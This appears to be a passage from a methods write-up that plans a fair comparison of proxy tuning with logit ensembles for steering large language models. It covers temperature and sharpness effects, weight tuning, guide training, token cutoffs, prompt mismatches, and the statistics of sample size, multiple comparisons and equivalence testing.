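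Sharpening the distribution does not affect greedy decoding, but under sampling it can look like an improvement in ability. If every model assigns 60% probability to the right answer on a two-option question, proxy tuning is right 60% of the time and the logit ensemble 69%, although both prefer the same answer. If every model assigns the right answer 40%, the ensemble is right only 31% of the time.

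Sharpness can also hurt the ensemble. In their programming experiments, Liu and colleagues needed only one success in ten attempts, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.8, dividing the logits by 0.8 before the softmax. Dropping S would act like lowering the temperature to 0.4 wherever the models agree. The attempts would become more alike, which could reduce the chance that any of them succeeds.

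Dividing all the logits by 1 + α − γ removes the difference in sharpness between the arms when the models agree. The arms can still differ in sharpness when the models disagree, so a test that samples outputs should also tune the temperature separately for each arm.

Greedy decoding is simpler for the main comparison, but the results then apply only to greedy decoding. Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score being measured. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. Sampling gives an expected score of 67%, while always choosing the likelier answer gives 75%.

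### Equal effort in choosing weights

Setting the guide's weight, α, to 1 is natural for proxy tuning but arbitrary for an ensemble. In case B, the logit ensemble's top answer is "1955" when α is 1 or 2. When α is 3, the correct answer, Paris, comes first with 42%, ahead of the year at 36% and Boston at 22%, without any subtraction. A test with α fixed at 1 would therefore make subtraction look responsible for an improvement that a heavier weight on the guide could also produce.

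Changing only the weighting can shift scores by as much as many of the differences that a test of the subtraction would look for. Fan and colleagues steered Llama-2 13B on five tasks, using the same L, G and S for their method and for ordinary proxy tuning. Choosing a new strength at every token raised the average score by 1.7 points with 7B guides and by 4.3 points with 1.1B guides (4.3 comes from the individual task scores; the averages printed in the paper imply 3.1). On MMLU with a 1.1B guide, proxy tuning with a fixed strength of 1 lowered the 13B model's score from 51.3% to 39.9%, while the adjustable strength lowered it only to 48.3%.

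Each arm should be tested with the same number of weights on one set of questions, then scored on another set, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. If ten weights were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score on 200 questions would be about 5 points above the average. Errors on the same questions are correlated, so the real effect would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever arm was tested with more weights.

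The ensemble and proxy tuning may do best at different values of α. The main comparison should use each method's best value, and the γ sweep should be run at both values. If the subtraction helps only at the α that suits proxy tuning, it is unnecessary in an ensemble with a better α.

### Training the guide for the formula

Xie and colleagues build on Consistent Proxy Tuning, which trains the guide G inside the combined formula, so that G + α(L − S), rather than G alone, predicts the right answer. They replace most of the expensive calls to L during training with a statistical approximation of its outputs.

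They varied the weight separately in training and at inference on two datasets, one about grammar and one about whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was generally highest when the two weights were about equal, although it fell when both were very large. They recommend weights between 0.6 and 1.4 and used 0.8 in their main experiments.

Training a guide for its eventual use can improve results substantially. Averaged over 11 datasets, ordinary proxy tuning scored 0.4 to 6.8 points below a fully tuned small model across four pairs of models. Consistent Proxy Tuning scored 1.5 to 7.7 points higher than ordinary proxy tuning. Some of that improvement may come from the guide learning from L during training rather than from matching the weights.

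The main test should use a guide that someone else trained on its own, since that is what most users of proxy tuning download. A guide trained inside L + G − S would be a poor choice for the γ sweep because it would have adapted to the subtraction, so removing S afterwards would handicap the ensemble. Training a separate guide for each arm would avoid this problem, but the guide in L + G could then learn to leave out whatever L already supplies, much as the reward model in Portable Reward Tuning leaves out what S supplies. This test could show that training can replace the subtraction, but not what the subtraction does for an existing guide.

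### The same candidate tokens and prompts

A rule that removes unlikely tokens can reintroduce the sharpness problem. In the example with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, sampling from the smallest set that holds 95% of the probability keeps all three tokens under proxy tuning but only two under the logit ensemble. A plausibility mask set at a tenth of the top token's probability has the same effect. Bendre and colleagues found that raising the threshold of such a mask in vision-language models made sampling steadily more similar to greedy decoding. A method whose cutoff removes more tokens could therefore gain from being closer to greedy decoding.

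The cleanest test applies no cutoff. If a sampled version needs one, it should compute the list of allowed tokens once at each position and use that list in every arm. The list should draw on both L and G, because tuning can introduce formatting to which L assigns very low probability. It should not depend on S, or S would still affect the ensemble that is meant to exclude it.

Prompts need similar care. In Liu and colleagues' chat experiments, the guide received special markers that S did not, so the subtraction combined two effects:

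G(chat) − S(plain) = [G(chat) − S(chat)] + [S(chat) − S(plain)]

The word in brackets after each model is the kind of prompt it received. The first difference on the right is the effect of tuning, and the second is the effect of the prompt on the untuned model. Suppose a token has a probability of 5% under both small models with the chat prompt, but 20% under S with the plain prompt. The subtraction divides the token's weight by four, even though tuning didn't change its probability.

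Running S with each prompt would show how much this matters. But the chat markers are unfamiliar to an untuned model, so neither version is clearly correct. It would be better to include some guides that need no special markers. Liu and colleagues trained their maths and trivia guides on a plain question-and-answer prompt, which can be given to all three models.

### How many questions the test needs

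Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference of size d between two systems. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / d²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two scores on a question. When each answer is simply right or wrong, and the gap between the systems is small, V is close to the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right.

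An unpaired analysis treats the two scores as independent, so V is 0.5 if each system is right half the time. Analysing the answers in pairs gives a smaller V because similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that V is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 50% accuracy that is 0.25, which halves the number of questions needed. Two arms that share L and G should disagree less often than typical pairs of models, but a pilot run would be needed to measure how much less.

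| Analysis | Questions to detect 2 points | Detectable with 1,319 questions | Detectable with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 9,800 | 5.5 points | 14.0 points |
| Paired, one arm alone right on 25% | 4,900 | 3.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Paired, one arm alone right on 10% | 1,950 | 2.4 points | 6.3 points |
| Paired, one arm alone right on 5% | 970 | 1.7 points | 4.4 points |

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so it would reliably reveal a two-point difference only if the arms disagreed on fewer than about 7% of them. TriviaQA's development set has 11,313 questions, which is enough under any of these assumptions. The last column is for datasets of the size Fei and colleagues used.

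Small samples also weaken some earlier evidence. Liu and colleagues used only 200 of the 1,000 problems in DS-1000. Their 13B combination scored 10.8 points below its guide, but with so few problems that gap is only a little over two standard errors in an unpaired analysis.

If answers are sampled, averaging several per question in each arm removes some of the noise. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 points in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 points in a paired one that averages many answers per problem. Repeated answers to one question are not independent, so the analysis has to treat the question as the unit.

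Multiple-choice tests require less computation. When a model answers with a single letter, the researcher can run L, G, S and U once per question, save their scores and calculate every arm and every value of γ from them. This works only if the prompt reliably makes the models begin their answers with a letter. Liu and colleagues avoided this approach on TruthfulQA because a model can express the same choice in several ways.

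The same idea can show how often the subtraction matters in longer answers, by running the models over fixed texts and counting the positions where L + G and L + G − S have different top choices (case B). The texts should come from both arms, since each method leads to different contexts. This count cannot replace a test of complete answers, because early changes can matter more than later ones. Liu and colleagues found that proxy tuning changed the large model's choices most often at the earliest positions. They also found that steering only the first few tokens had limited success, because the large model tended to start repeating itself.

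Six arms give 15 possible pairs, and about one in twenty comparisons would look significant by chance if the arms didn't differ. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can apply Holm's correction to all 15. The smallest p-value would then have to be below 0.0033, and detecting the same difference at that threshold takes about 1.8 times as many questions. Choosing proxy tuning versus the logit ensemble as the main comparison in advance avoids the need for most of the extra questions.

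### What would count as no benefit

A difference that fails to reach significance does not show that the subtraction is useless, since the test may have been too small. Showing that the subtraction makes little difference requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible range for the difference lies entirely within limits chosen beforehand. If the limits are two percentage points either way and there is no true difference, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 2,100 questions when the versions with and without subtraction disagree on 10% of them, and about 5,400 when they disagree on 25%.

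*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the procedure finds no difference. Proxy tuning allows stricter checks. With α and γ both at 1, its output must match the guide's when L = S and the large base model's when G = S. If either check fails by more than rounding error, the code is wrong and its comparison with the ensemble is invalid.
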